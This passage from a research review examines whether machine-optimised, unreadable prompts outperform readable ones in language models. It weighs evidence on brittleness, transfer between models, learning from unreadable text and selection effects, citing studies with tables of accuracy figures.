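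To test brittleness, Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and measured how much the model's output changed. It generally changed more for the twins than for the originals. They had thought the twins would probably be less sensitive, because a few recognisable words such as "aerate" would determine the output and the rest would have little effect.

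This is the best evidence for premise 3 in their paper, but there is a more mundane explanation. The search adjusted the tokens until together they fitted 100 particular responses, so almost any replacement will worsen the fit, whereas natural sentences contain many words that can be replaced with little effect on a model's output. The result also depends on which replacement is used. Replying to the work on evil twins, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of common tokens instead of a single marker and found that such changes affect natural prompts in much the same way as machine-made ones.

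The effect of shuffling varied between model families. Shuffling damaged the original prompt more than its optimised twin in essentially all of the 100 pairs with the Pythia models, in 97% with Phi-2 and in 25% with Mistral. With Vicuna the share was 52% when the search started from arbitrary tokens and 39% when it started from a GPT-4 guess. If the twins' brittleness came from patterns in language that all these models had learned, it would be odd for the twins to be much sturdier than natural prompts in some families and more fragile in another.

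Ishibashi and colleagues found that shuffling AutoPrompt's tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2% on one dataset, while shuffling the handwritten prompt lowered it only from 95.1% to 92.7%. But the difference may not be due to the prompts, because the model given the handwritten prompt had been fine-tuned on the task and hardly needed a prompt. On the other dataset, the two lost nearly the same share of their accuracy, 10% and 9%.

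### Transfer between models

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins made with Vicuna-7B to a range of other models. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3, where 3 meant that it faithfully answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75 of the 100, slightly more than Vicuna-7B's own 71, and GPT-4 got it on 62. Claude 3 Haiku did worst, with 36 top ratings and 59 of the lowest, and was the only model to get the top rating on fewer than half. These are all old models, but the results show that garbled prompts can carry over to models from other companies.

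But ordinary meaning would also transfer between models. Anyone who reads "aerate soil" and something like "ways" in a prompt can guess its purpose, and Gemini presumably responds to the same words. Transfer was informative in the image experiments because people could not see the changes, so the networks could not have been responding to anything a person would recognise. The twins can contain recognisable words, so their transfer could come from ordinary meaning.

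Prompts that describe a task, rather than standing in for a particular request, transfer less well. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, used AutoPrompt to find prompts that make a model complete facts, such as where a person was born. They then tried prompts found with one version of BERT on other models:

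| Model tested | AutoPrompt's prompts for that model | AutoPrompt's prompts for BERT | Handwritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.1% | 50.1% | 34.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 44.1% | 37.8% | 31.6% |
| T5-large | 42.0% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| GPT-2 | 11.4% | 4.7% | 7.2% |

The borrowed prompts lost accuracy on all three new models but still beat the handwritten prompts on two of them. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would score 26.9%, so on T5-large the borrowed prompts may have done little more than indicate what type of answer to give.

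Prompts sometimes transferred better when one model proposed tokens during the search and another chose among them. In prompts from the best pair, BERT and T5, 86.0% of the words were real English words, compared with 81.7% for BERT alone. The results don't consistently support the idea that transfer depends on ordinary language, because another pair reached 88.6% but transferred no better than BERT alone.

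Another result fits poorly with premise 3. Across the six ways of running the search, the closer the prompts were in meaning to handwritten ones, the more accurate they were on the model that produced them, with a correlation above 0.9. Six is a small sample, and the runs used different models, so the correlation may only reflect that BERT is good at this task and also easy to find sensible prompts for. Even so, one would not expect this correlation if the useful part of a prompt were the part that people can't understand.

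Fluent prompts can also transfer poorly. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for instructions in good English that have nothing to do with the task, and found some that raise accuracy. They report that the effects are highly specific to the combination of model and benchmark. On the largest of their four models, a single prompt shared across seven benchmarks did as well on average as a separate prompt for each, but on the other three models it did worse. So much of what these prompts exploit seems to be a quirk of a particular model. In the debate about images, Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which did not transfer, were the ones that counted as bugs.

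Researchers don't agree on how model size affects transfer. Melamed and colleagues found that twins made with large Pythia models worked well on small ones, but twins made with small models worked badly on large ones. In the fact-completion experiments, however, prompts from larger models lost more accuracy when transferred. The two groups used different tasks and models, and neither has a firm explanation.

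### Fluent twins

Melamed and colleagues also tried two ways of making the twins easier to read. One was to add a fluency penalty to the loss, which grows as the model assigns the prompt a lower probability. The other was to remove about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens, leaving only those that occur in English text.

The smaller vocabulary removed the foreign letters and odd symbols without making the twins measurably worse, but twins found with the fluency penalty were further from the original than ordinary twins in 70% of comparisons. The individual pairs are noisy because each search started from a randomly picked GPT-4 guess, and some guesses were much better than others. For a question about the first use of atomic weapons, the fluent search happened to start at a distance of 6.3 and the ordinary one at 28.3, and the fluent twin ended up closer to the original. Over 100 prompts,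 these differences in starting guesses should mostly even out.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears for premise 4, that making a prompt meaningful removes useful information. The best prompt in this experiment is the original, which is a normal English sentence and has a distance of exactly zero. The penalty therefore made the search worse at finding the best prompt but can't have ruled it out. Perhaps a search that swaps one token at a time has trouble getting from one fluent sentence to another when all the prompts in between are garbled.

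More recent work suggests that a better search can avoid unreadable prompts. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) attribute these prompts to the way researchers pose the task. Very many strings make a given answer likely, and a search that considers only the answer does not favour the few that make sense. They instead sample prompts from a Bayesian posterior, which combines how likely a prompt makes the answer with how plausible the prompt was to begin with. They report prompts that are both effective and readable.

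### Learning from unreadable text

The strongest evidence for non-robust features in images was that a new network could learn from them. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to show something similar for text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, a title they adapted from Ilyas and colleagues.

They started with a readable sentence, shuffled its words and mixed in exclamation marks. A search then swapped tokens to make the string x easier for models to turn back into the original sentence S:

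$$\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here M runs over two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and t over instructions such as a request to translate the string into natural language. The results look garbled. One mixes code fragments, brackets and stray words, though a patient reader can find "Carly", "collected", "starfish with", "arms", "seastar" and the numbers 7, 5 and 14. The original sentence was about how many starfish Carly had collected and how many arms they had.

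Duan and colleagues first tested whether models can use such strings. They wrote questions in normal English about a passage that was readable, unreadable or merely shuffled with special characters added. One set of passages, SynContextQA, states facts about invented companies and people, so that models can't answer from memory. The other, SimGSM8K, consists of 100 fairly easy maths problems. These are the average accuracies:

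| Passages | Models tested | Readable | Unreadable | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynContextQA | The two used in the search | 93% | 90% | 48% |
| SynContextQA | Five others | 98% | 80% | 54% |
| SimGSM8K | The two used in the search | 74% | 31% | 16% |
| SimGSM8K | Five others | 88% | 54% | 27% |

The five others include GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. The unreadable strings hold information that models not used in the search can use, and more of it than shuffled words do. The larger Llama got 75% on the unreadable maths problems, well above the two models used in the search. That suggests a general ability to interpret messy text more than a code that only similar networks share.

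Duan and colleagues also tested whether models can learn from unreadable text, not just read it. They took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and made an unreadable version of each instruction, leaving the answers in normal English. They then fine-tuned three models on the unreadable instructions, and GPT-4o compared them with the same models fine-tuned on the readable ones. The models trained on unreadable text won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the comparisons, where 50% means no difference.

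On its own, a tie proves little. The answers were the same in both cases, and a model can learn a good deal about how to reply just from seeing good replies. Duan and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models on random tokens in place of the instructions, and on no instructions at all. These are the scores on MixEval, a collection of questions from many other tests:

| Model and questions | Readable | Unreadable | Random | Empty |
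|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, all | 55.7% | 54.7% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all | 60.5% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, all | 76.0% | 74.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, multiple choice only | 54.5% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

On the full set, readable instructions raised scores over empty instructions by 4.1 points for the smaller Llama, 2.3 for Gemma and 12.9 for the larger Llama. Unreadable instructions raised them by 3.1, 2.3 and 11.7 points, which is at least three quarters of the readable gain for each model. However, both gains were small for the two smaller models. On multiple-choice questions, the smaller Llama did best with no instructions, and it did better with random tokens than with either the readable or the unreadable text. Most of the evidence that models learned from the unreadable strings therefore comes from the larger Llama.

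The result did not extend easily to harder material. Duan and colleagues made unreadable versions of 1,333 maths problems and fine-tuned models on them. On other unreadable problems, these models averaged 31.8% accuracy, compared with 20.6% after training on readable problems and 14.5% after training with the problems left out. But the researchers say that training on unreadable maths generally did not match training on readable maths. They suspect that the problems were too long for the search to find good unreadable versions.

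### Ordinary meaning in disorder

The optimised strings seem to resemble the image result in that they are unreadable, they work on other models, and a new model can learn from them. But they still contain words from the original text, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge. When they barred the original tokens from the search and started it without any natural words, the results became much worse. They also found that the tokens with the most effect on the model's internal state tended to come from the original sentence.

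This is unsurprising because the search rewards strings from which a model can reconstruct a particular English sentence, and the simplest way to make "starfish" recoverable is to leave "starfish" in the string. When asked to translate the strings back, models reproduced the original sentence exactly in 56% of cases for SynContextQA and 66% for SimGSM8K.

Duan and colleagues try to answer the objection by testing shortened versions that keep only the most influential tokens of the original, in their original order. With 70% of the tokens, the larger Llama solved 24% of the maths problems, compared with 75% from the unreadable strings. They argue from this that the strings contain more than keywords. But in the example they print, the unreadable version has all three numbers while the shortened version has lost the number 14, so nobody could solve the problem from the shortened version, however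 well they understood the keywords.

The shuffled passages are a better control, because they start from all the words of the original and still did far worse than the searched strings. The search therefore adds something, but it may be only partial order, which would keep "starfish" next to "with", or extra tokens that hint at how the words belong together. Either could also help a person reconstruct the passage.

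Models can read text that has an ordinary meaning but is hard for people to understand. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents without regard to human readability. The models mixed abbreviations, symbols, emojis and several languages. Llama-3-8B's perplexity on the passages rose from 9.6 to 176.6, and university students did worse on questions about them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. The texts also worked on other companies' models, though not equally well. DeepSeek's model kept about 96% of its usual accuracy on text compressed by GPT-5.4, but only 74% on text compressed by Kimi. No one searched for these strings token by token, and all their content came from readable documents. High perplexity, poor human understanding and transfer between models can therefore occur together without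 anything like a non-robust feature.

Evidence from inside the models does not distinguish between the two explanations. *Intriguing properties of language models*, a George Washington University summary of later work by some of the evil-twins researchers, reports that a simple classifier can distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones using a few of the model's internal values. But erasing the most informative values did not consistently hurt the optimised prompts more than the natural ones. That fits the idea that models process garbled prompts with the same mechanisms as normal text. It would also fit premise 3, because image classifiers use non-robust features on ordinary photographs too.

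The image experiment was convincing because, in the version with the fixed rule, the visible content of every picture pointed to the wrong label. Duan and colleagues' experiment has no equivalent, since the visible words point to the right answer. To create one, researchers would alter an instruction such as "Name two ways to aerate soil" until models treated it as a request for something else, such as a poem about winter, while its recognisable words were still about soil. They would pair the altered instruction with a poem, do the same for thousands of other instructions, and train a new model on the result. If that model then followed normal instructions correctly, it must have learned from something other than the words a person can see. If it wrote poems when people asked about soil, it would have learned from the visible words instead.

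Scrambled ordinary meaning can't explain the prompts that Diao and colleagues found. Evil twins and Duan and colleagues' strings each have an original whose meaning they can preserve, but Diao and colleagues' search started from labels and had no original. Their prompt "go such time part event city" doesn't contain a scrambled request to name the role of a sentence in a medical abstract. The research on twins and unreadable passages therefore offers little support for premise 3 and doesn't explain the prompts that inspired it.

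## Whether meaningless prompts outperform readable ones

Premise 2 of Diao and colleagues' argument is that the learned prompts mean nothing to people but make the model more accurate. The learned prompts did better than handwritten ones, but nobody had adjusted the handwritten prompts to the data, so the lead combines the benefit of searching with any benefit of allowing prompts that make no sense. To separate the two, researchers have to put readable prompts through the same selection.

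### Gibberish from reinforcement learning

In RLPrompt, the method of Deng and colleagues, a small language model writes the prompt one token at a time. Reinforcement learning trains a thin layer added to this small model, so that it becomes more likely to write prompts with high scores. The model that does the task stays unchanged. Deng and colleagues tested prompts of two and five tokens on RoBERTa-large, with 16 labelled examples per class for the search and another 16 for validation. These are some of the accuracies:

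| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 82.8% | 76.9% | 68.6% |
| Handwritten instructions | 89.0% | 54.8% | 66.7% |
| Handwritten instructions, edited by a search | 87.1% | 65.4% | 69.4% |
| Labelled demonstrations | 85.9% | 74.9% | 72.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 75.0% | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 92.5% | 80.2% | 75.8% |

(The paper prints an average of 58.5% for the instructions, but the seven scores behind it average 66.7%.)

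RLPrompt's gibberish beat the handwritten prompt on every task, by 7.2 points on average, but AutoPrompt's strings, which are also gibberish, did 11.9 points worse than the handwritten prompt. The handwritten instructions did better than the handwritten prompt on five of the seven tasks. Taking the better of the two on each task raises the human average to 70.6% and cuts RLPrompt's lead to 5.2 points. This gain comes from choosing between only two readable candidates, although choosing by test score slightly inflates the human average.

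RLPrompt also beat the handwritten prompt with other label words. With "bad" and "good" in place of "terrible" and "great", RLPrompt got 91.2% on film reviews and the handwritten prompt got 79.7%. With "negative" and "positive", the figures were 92.2% and 76.8%.

Deng and colleagues also had GPT-2 rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa, and scored the results for content, style and fluency together. Unlike Diao and colleagues' experiment, this one included a control prompt of five random tokens. It scored 34.7, compared with 33.6 for no prompt and 61.4 for the learned prompts, so the search's choice of tokens mattered. Three handwritten prompts averaged 53.4 with a standard deviation of 7.9, so the best of them must have scored at least 58. Using that one would have closed more than half of the gap between the handwritten average and the learned prompts.

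Some prompts worked well on models other than the one they were found on. With two-token prompts found on a medium-sized GPT-2, RoBERTa-large classified 90.5% of film reviews correctly, compared with 90.7% for prompts found on RoBERTa-large itself. Prompts from four of the six other models beat the handwritten prompt on RoBERTa-large. But with prompts from the smallest RoBERTa, the four GPT-2 models classified only 59.3% to 65.5% of reviews correctly, where guessing would get about 50% right. Deng and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer better from small models to large ones than from large to small. Larger models also classify better in general, which may explain part of this pattern.

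### The best of 160 random strings

In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much of such success comes simply from trying many prompts. They varied the separator, the short text between the input and the answer, for which people typically use "Answer:". They drew 160 strings of random tokens, scored each on 64 labelled examples, and tested the best one on new examples. Every prompt also contained one demonstration.

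They used nine text classification tasks and eight models. For seven of the models, they also report how a random string does without any selection, and how the best of 160 natural phrases does. A language model produced these phrases without seeing the task, so they read like ordinary text but are unlikely to be relevant. These are the average accuracies over the nine tasks:

| Model | "Answer:" | Random string, unselected | Best of 160 random strings | Best of 160 natural phrases |
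|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5% | 46.9% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3% | 45.1% | 61.5% | 62.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4% | 60.8% | 75.5% | 76.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0% | 73.3% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8% | 60.7% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 79.2% | 76.3% | 81.9% | 80.9% |
| Average | 65.3% | 60.6% | 71.2% | 71.5% |

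An unselected random string did worse than "Answer:" on every model, but the best of 160 random strings beat it on every model, by about 10% in relative terms. A meaningless string is therefore usually a bad separator, but random strings vary enough that searching through 160 of them finds a good one.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If k strings have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best score will on average be about

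$$\mu + c_k\,\sigma$$

where c_k is 0 for one string, 1.54 for ten and 2.67 for 160. Suppose first that all 160 strings have a true accuracy of 60%. On 64 examples, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best will score about 76%. On new examples it will fall back to 60%, because it was never better than the others.

Suppose that the true accuracies also differ, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and the best score will be about 83%. Half of its lead over the average is luck, so the selected string will get about 71% on new examples, which is still 11 points better than a typical string. A human-written separator with a true accuracy of 65% would beat the typical string and lose to the selected one, as "Answer:" did in the experiment.

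The fair comparison is therefore between the last two columns of the table, which both show the best of 160 candidates. The natural phrases did 0.3 points better on average. Lu and colleagues also let the language model see three training examples before it wrote its phrases, which should have made them more relevant to the task. These phrases improved on the random strings by only 0.9% in relative terms. When each type of separator was selected in the same way, it made little difference whether it was nonsense, irrelevant English or something closer to the task.

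The benefit of the search also depended on the model. The best random string beat "Answer:" by an average of 8.9 points on the four models without instruction tuning (further training on instructions and good responses to them) and by 1.9 points on the three models with it. Some of the larger gains came from tasks where "Answer:" worked very badly. When GPT-2 Large sorted questions into six types, it got 9.5% right with "Answer:", which is worse than guessing, and 34.5% with the selected random strings.

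Lu and colleagues estimate that a random separator has a 40% chance, on average, of beating "Answer:". That figure comes from four models and one task, classifying news articles, on which "Answer:" is a weak separator for some of the models. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the chance was 21.4% with random tokens and 14.6% with natural phrases.

How well a string works also depends partly on the demonstration it is used with. Using GPT-2 XL on news articles, Lu and colleagues found the best separator for each of five demonstrations, then tried it with the other four. The separators averaged 80.6% with the demonstrations they were chosen for and 70.5% with the others, which is still well above the 57.9% of an average random string.

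Lu and colleagues' results on school maths problems are much weaker evidence. Mistral 7B solved 38.3% of the problems with "Let's think step by step", 37.8% with an average random string and 47.3% with the best random string. But all the scores for individual runs are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they chose and scored the strings on the same 64 problems. If all 160 strings were equally good and each answer were independently right or wrong by chance, the best string would score about 54%. Some problems are easy or hard with any string, so chance would raise the best score by less than that. Even so, it could explain the best string's whole gain.

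### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, avoided the problem of selection by writing all their prompts before testing any. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. They wrote more than 30 templates, which differed in the text around the two sentences:

| Type of template | Text in the template |
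|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | None |

Most of the models trained on 4 to 256 examples in the given template, so the experiment mainly measures how fast a model learns with each template. GPT-3 instead had 16 demonstrations in its prompt. In this few-shot setting, every model did as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Results for misleading templates varied between models. Null templates generally did much worse, so having some text around the sentences evidently helped, even if it was an irrelevant remark about fish stock.

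These irrelevant prompts performed only as well as the sensible ones. That fits Lu and colleagues' results, where prompts outperformed "Answer:" only after a search had selected them. Webson and Pavlick also mention an earlier comparison by Logan and colleagues, in which handwritten prompts did better on average than prompts found by several automatic searches.

The label words mattered far more than the template. In one test with 32 training examples, accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" stood for "implied" and "no" for "not implied" than when the two were swapped. Models also often learned faster from an irrelevant or misleading template with "yes" and "no" than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". A handwritten prompt with badly chosen label words therefore does not fairly represent readable prompts in general.

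Instruction tuning made a difference when models had no training examples for the task being tested. Webson and Pavlick tested three versions of T0, a model trained on many tasks with handwritten instructions. The smallest did no better with instructive templates than with misleading or irrelevant ones. A larger version did better with instructive templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones. T0++, which was the same size as the larger version but trained on more tasks, did better with instructive templates than with any other type.

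But T0++ could still succeed with the wrong instruction. It scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. If it had judged the grammar, it would have scored only 52.7%, because all the sentences are grammatical.

### Demonstrations with words removed

Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, started with labelled demonstrations in normal English rather than random strings, and deleted tokens while leaving the rest in order. Their evolutionary search, PromptQuine, begins with 30 copies of the same prompt. At each step it copies some of the better prompts, deletes between one and four random tokens from each copy, and scores the copies on a few labelled examples. Only the new copies can enter the next population, which keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of prompt. After trying up to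 10,000 prompts, it uses 200 validation examples to choose the final prompt.

Wang and colleagues compared this with several other methods on six classification tasks, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One rival was Promptbreeder, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an instruction and keeps the versions that score best. They placed its instructions together with complete demonstrations. The average accuracies were:

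| Prompt | One demonstration per class | Four-shot version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Complete demonstrations and Promptbreeder's instructions | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Demonstrations pruned by PromptQuine | 77.5% | 81.3% |

The comparison with Promptbreeder is better evidence for ungrammatical prompts than a win over an untuned handwritten prompt, because both methods searched for their prompts. PromptQuine led by 1.7 points with one demonstration per class and by 6.1 points with more, and about four fifths of the larger lead came from two tasks. On judging whether one sentence implies another, pruned demonstrations got 78.6% and Promptbreeder got 59.6%. Accuracy on this task was slightly lower with more complete demonstrations, so they may have been hurting performance. PromptQuine could shorten them, but the version of Promptbreeder in this comparison had to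 keep them whole. A search that removed only whole demonstrations, and so left readable text, would show how much of the gain depends on broken grammar.

The pruned prompts are also far from meaningless. With one demonstration per class, PromptQuine deleted about half the tokens but usually kept the label words. Deleting those as well lowered accuracy slightly on average, and deleting whole answers lowered it a lot on most tasks. By the definitions used for Diao and colleagues' prompts, the pruned prompts are relevant to the task but not fluent.

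Small differences in the starting text mattered as much as the pruning. Wang and colleagues tried three templates that differed mainly in separators, spacing and minor wording, and the pruned prompts scored between 60.8% and 75.1% on the implication task. Pruning itself had added 7.3 points on that task.

Their best-known example uses MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and an old model, InstructGPT. Without any instruction, the model solved 17.7% of the problems. With an instruction from an earlier automatic search, which begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and ends by asking for the right answer, it solved 81.5%. Pruning shortened the instruction to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which anyone can still understand, and accuracy rose to 86.7%. The original instruction therefore added 63.8 points and the deletions another 5.2.

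Wang and colleagues also retested RLPrompt, whose strings do look like nonsense. On RoBERTa-large, these strings averaged 63.5% over the six tasks, 14.4 points more than demonstrations. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for which the search found new strings, they averaged 67.5%, 2.1 points less than demonstrations. This reversal is partly because RoBERTa, a masked model, makes poor use of demonstrations. PIQA, a common-sense test with two possible answers, was a clear exception on the Llama model, where RLPrompt's strings got 85.9% and demonstrations got 75.4%.

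### Prompts that language models write

An optimiser can keep its prompts in ordinary language by having a language model write the candidates. An early example, OPRO, shows the model its previous prompts with their scores and asks for a new one. Lu and colleagues gave OPRO the same budget as their random search, 160 candidates. It averaged 71.4% on the seven models in the table, compared with 71.2% for the best random strings. A variant that showed the model earlier prompts and scores without any instructions averaged 72.3%.

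Even a language model sometimes proposes a meaningless separator. For news articles with Llama 2 7B, OPRO's best separator was "The new text is the following:", and the variant's was "00:57". Both scored 92.2% on the 64 examples, as did the best random string.

On the eighth model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama, one version of EvoPrompt did better than the random search. EvoPrompt uses a language model to combine and revise instructions in an evolutionary search. This version averaged 77.1% over seven tasks, compared with 73.7% for the selected random strings and 71.1% for the better of two sets of handwritten instructions.

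More recent optimisers give the language model more information. The one in *GEPA* (2025) reviews what a system did on each attempt and draws general rules from its mistakes. Across six tasks, it outperformed a form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average, using up to 35 times fewer attempts. It also beat MIPROv2, then the leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%. These results show that readable instructions can express much of what a search learns, but neither of the methods GEPA was compared with searched for meaningless prompts.

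*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) comes closer to the question by comparing GEPA with a search for very short cues placed at the start of the model's response. It tests two base models, which have had no instruction tuning. For one of them, Qwen3-14B-Base, GEPA wrote a 64-token instruction on how to reason, and the cue search found "Alright,". The model solved 79.3% of one set of maths problems with the instruction and 86.6% with the cue. On a harder set, it solved 59.2% and 72.1%. Of the two methods, only GEPA used the correct answers.

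"Alright," is an ordinary word, but it contains no advice about mathematics. So text with almost no content can beat a sensible instruction found by search. However, the experiment used only one GEPA run per model, and one would expect an instruction to help a base model least.

Optimisers that produce readable prompts also fail in other ways. In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025), OPRO changed the names of the two permitted answers to "Positive" and "Negative" in a prompt for Gemma 2 9B. The model answered with the new names, and all those answers counted as invalid. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which covers eight models, some optimisers could not improve the original prompt in any of three attempts and returned it unchanged.

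Even a successful search may improve less than its score implies. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) tracked individual questions while GPT-5 revised prompts for two smaller models. In five of nine settings, the number of answers that changed between right and wrong was at least five times the net change. In one case, 17 answers changed, but the net change was only one. The same could be true of Diao and colleagues' smaller gains.

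A prompt can also become worse by gaining sensible instructions. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed the revisions that three optimisers, including GEPA, had made for five models, including GPT-5.2. For each pair of consecutive prompts, they recorded what had changed and how much accuracy rose or fell. Then they adjusted for differences between the earlier prompts, such as length and remaining room for improvement. Their main analysis used 2,095 pairs, and four associations survived correction for the large number of comparisons:

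| Change to the prompt | Type of task | Associated difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential reasoning | −6.0 points |
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +6.2 points |
| General directives such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

The first row suggests that irrelevant text can do harm, at least on these tasks. The third shows that a clear, relevant instruction can still go with lower accuracy. But Gong and Wen do not claim that the edits caused the differences, because an optimiser may add directives when a prompt is already doing badly, and it often changes several things at once. The result for mathematics also comes largely from MultiArith. Gong and Wen studied only optimisers that write instructions, so their data cannot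 be used to compare those instructions with nonsense.

### Newer and larger models

The most direct recent test is the search for fluent but irrelevant instructions by Batorski and colleagues. A language model wrote 24 candidates, and in each of three further rounds it wrote 24 variations on the best five. Filters rejected any prompt that contained words related to the task. The rival was PromptWizard, an optimiser that writes relevant instructions. Batorski and colleagues also tried seven standard prompting methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step. These are the average accuracies over seven benchmarks:

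| Model | Best standard method | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

Irrelevant prompts did better than PromptWizard's prompts on three models and about as well on the fourth. On the two smallest models, neither optimiser beat the best standard method. The result for the largest model is evidence against the idea that nonsense helps only weak models.

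However, the standard methods may have done unusually badly on that model. With their prompts, it solved between 47% and 83% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 92% with the irrelevant prompts. The five models Gong and Wen tested, including the similarly sized Qwen3-32B, averaged 97% on GSM8K and MultiArith before any optimisation. Some of the standard prompts may therefore have caused a problem with how the 27B model set out or finished its answers, and the irrelevant prompts may have avoided it. If so, the irrelevant prompts raised accuracy without making the model better at maths.

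Batorski and colleagues also tried gibberish, made mostly of digits, punctuation and unpronounceable clusters of consonants, but only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The 27B model answered 55.2% correctly with gibberish, compared with 54.4% with fluent irrelevant prompts and 49.6% with PromptWizard. The percentages imply a test of 90 questions, so gibberish beat PromptWizard by about five questions. The gibberish also contained some plain English about the format of the answer, which may have been what helped.

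There seems to be no published comparison of optimised gibberish with equally optimised readable prompts on a current frontier model. Batorski and colleagues leave larger models to future work, Gong and Wen tested GPT-5.2 but not with gibberish, and most searches for gibberish have used models that are now small or old. Lu and colleagues' method could be applied to a frontier model because it needs only the model's answers. Scoring 160 random strings and 160 readable prompts on 64 examples would take 20,480 short answers per task. Finding suitable tasks would be harder, because no prompt can do much better on a task where the model already gets 97% right.

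## How a meaningless prompt changes the model's answer

When Lu and colleagues tried 160 random strings, some made a model much more accurate than others. Selecting the best strings doesn't explain why they work. In premise 3 of their argument, Diao and colleagues assume that the useful part is a pattern people can't make sense of. But a string might also help because it offsets the model's preference for one label word, or because a few of its words produce the whole effect. Some extra text may even help almost regardless of which words it contains.

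### A preference for one label word

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that when a prompt contained four labelled film reviews as examples, changing only their order could move a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The paper traced such swings to three biases in the model, which favours labels that are frequent in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. When it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

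These biases typically shift all the model's answers in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 answered "Positive" too often because it gave that label more than half of the probability even for many negative reviews. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it right 94% of the time, since it generally gave "Positive" a higher probability for positive reviews than for negative ones.

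To estimate the shift without labelled examples, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, even though the prompt had one demonstration of each class. Their correction, contextual calibration, chooses the label y with the largest value of

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A})}$$

where x is the real input. With two label words, this is the same as adding a constant to the score s, the log probability of "great" minus the log probability of "terrible".

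Here is an example with invented numbers. The second column shows how much of the two label words' combined probability goes to "great". A meaningless prompt then adds 1.39 to every score, which is exactly enough to bring "N/A" to zero:

| Input | Share for "great" | Score without the prompt | Score with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Positive review 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
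| Positive review 2 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 1.19 |
| Positive review 3 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| Positive review 4 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.54 |
| Negative review 1 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.29 |
| Negative review 2 | 0.15 | −1.73 | −0.35 |
| Negative review 3 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.81 |
| Negative review 4 | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.56 |

The model answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The prompt corrects three answers and makes one correct answer wrong, so the model gets seven of the eight reviews right, up from five. A prompt that added 1.0 would get all eight right. A search that tests strings on labelled examples would favour such a prompt, although its words say nothing about films and don't change the ranking of the reviews.

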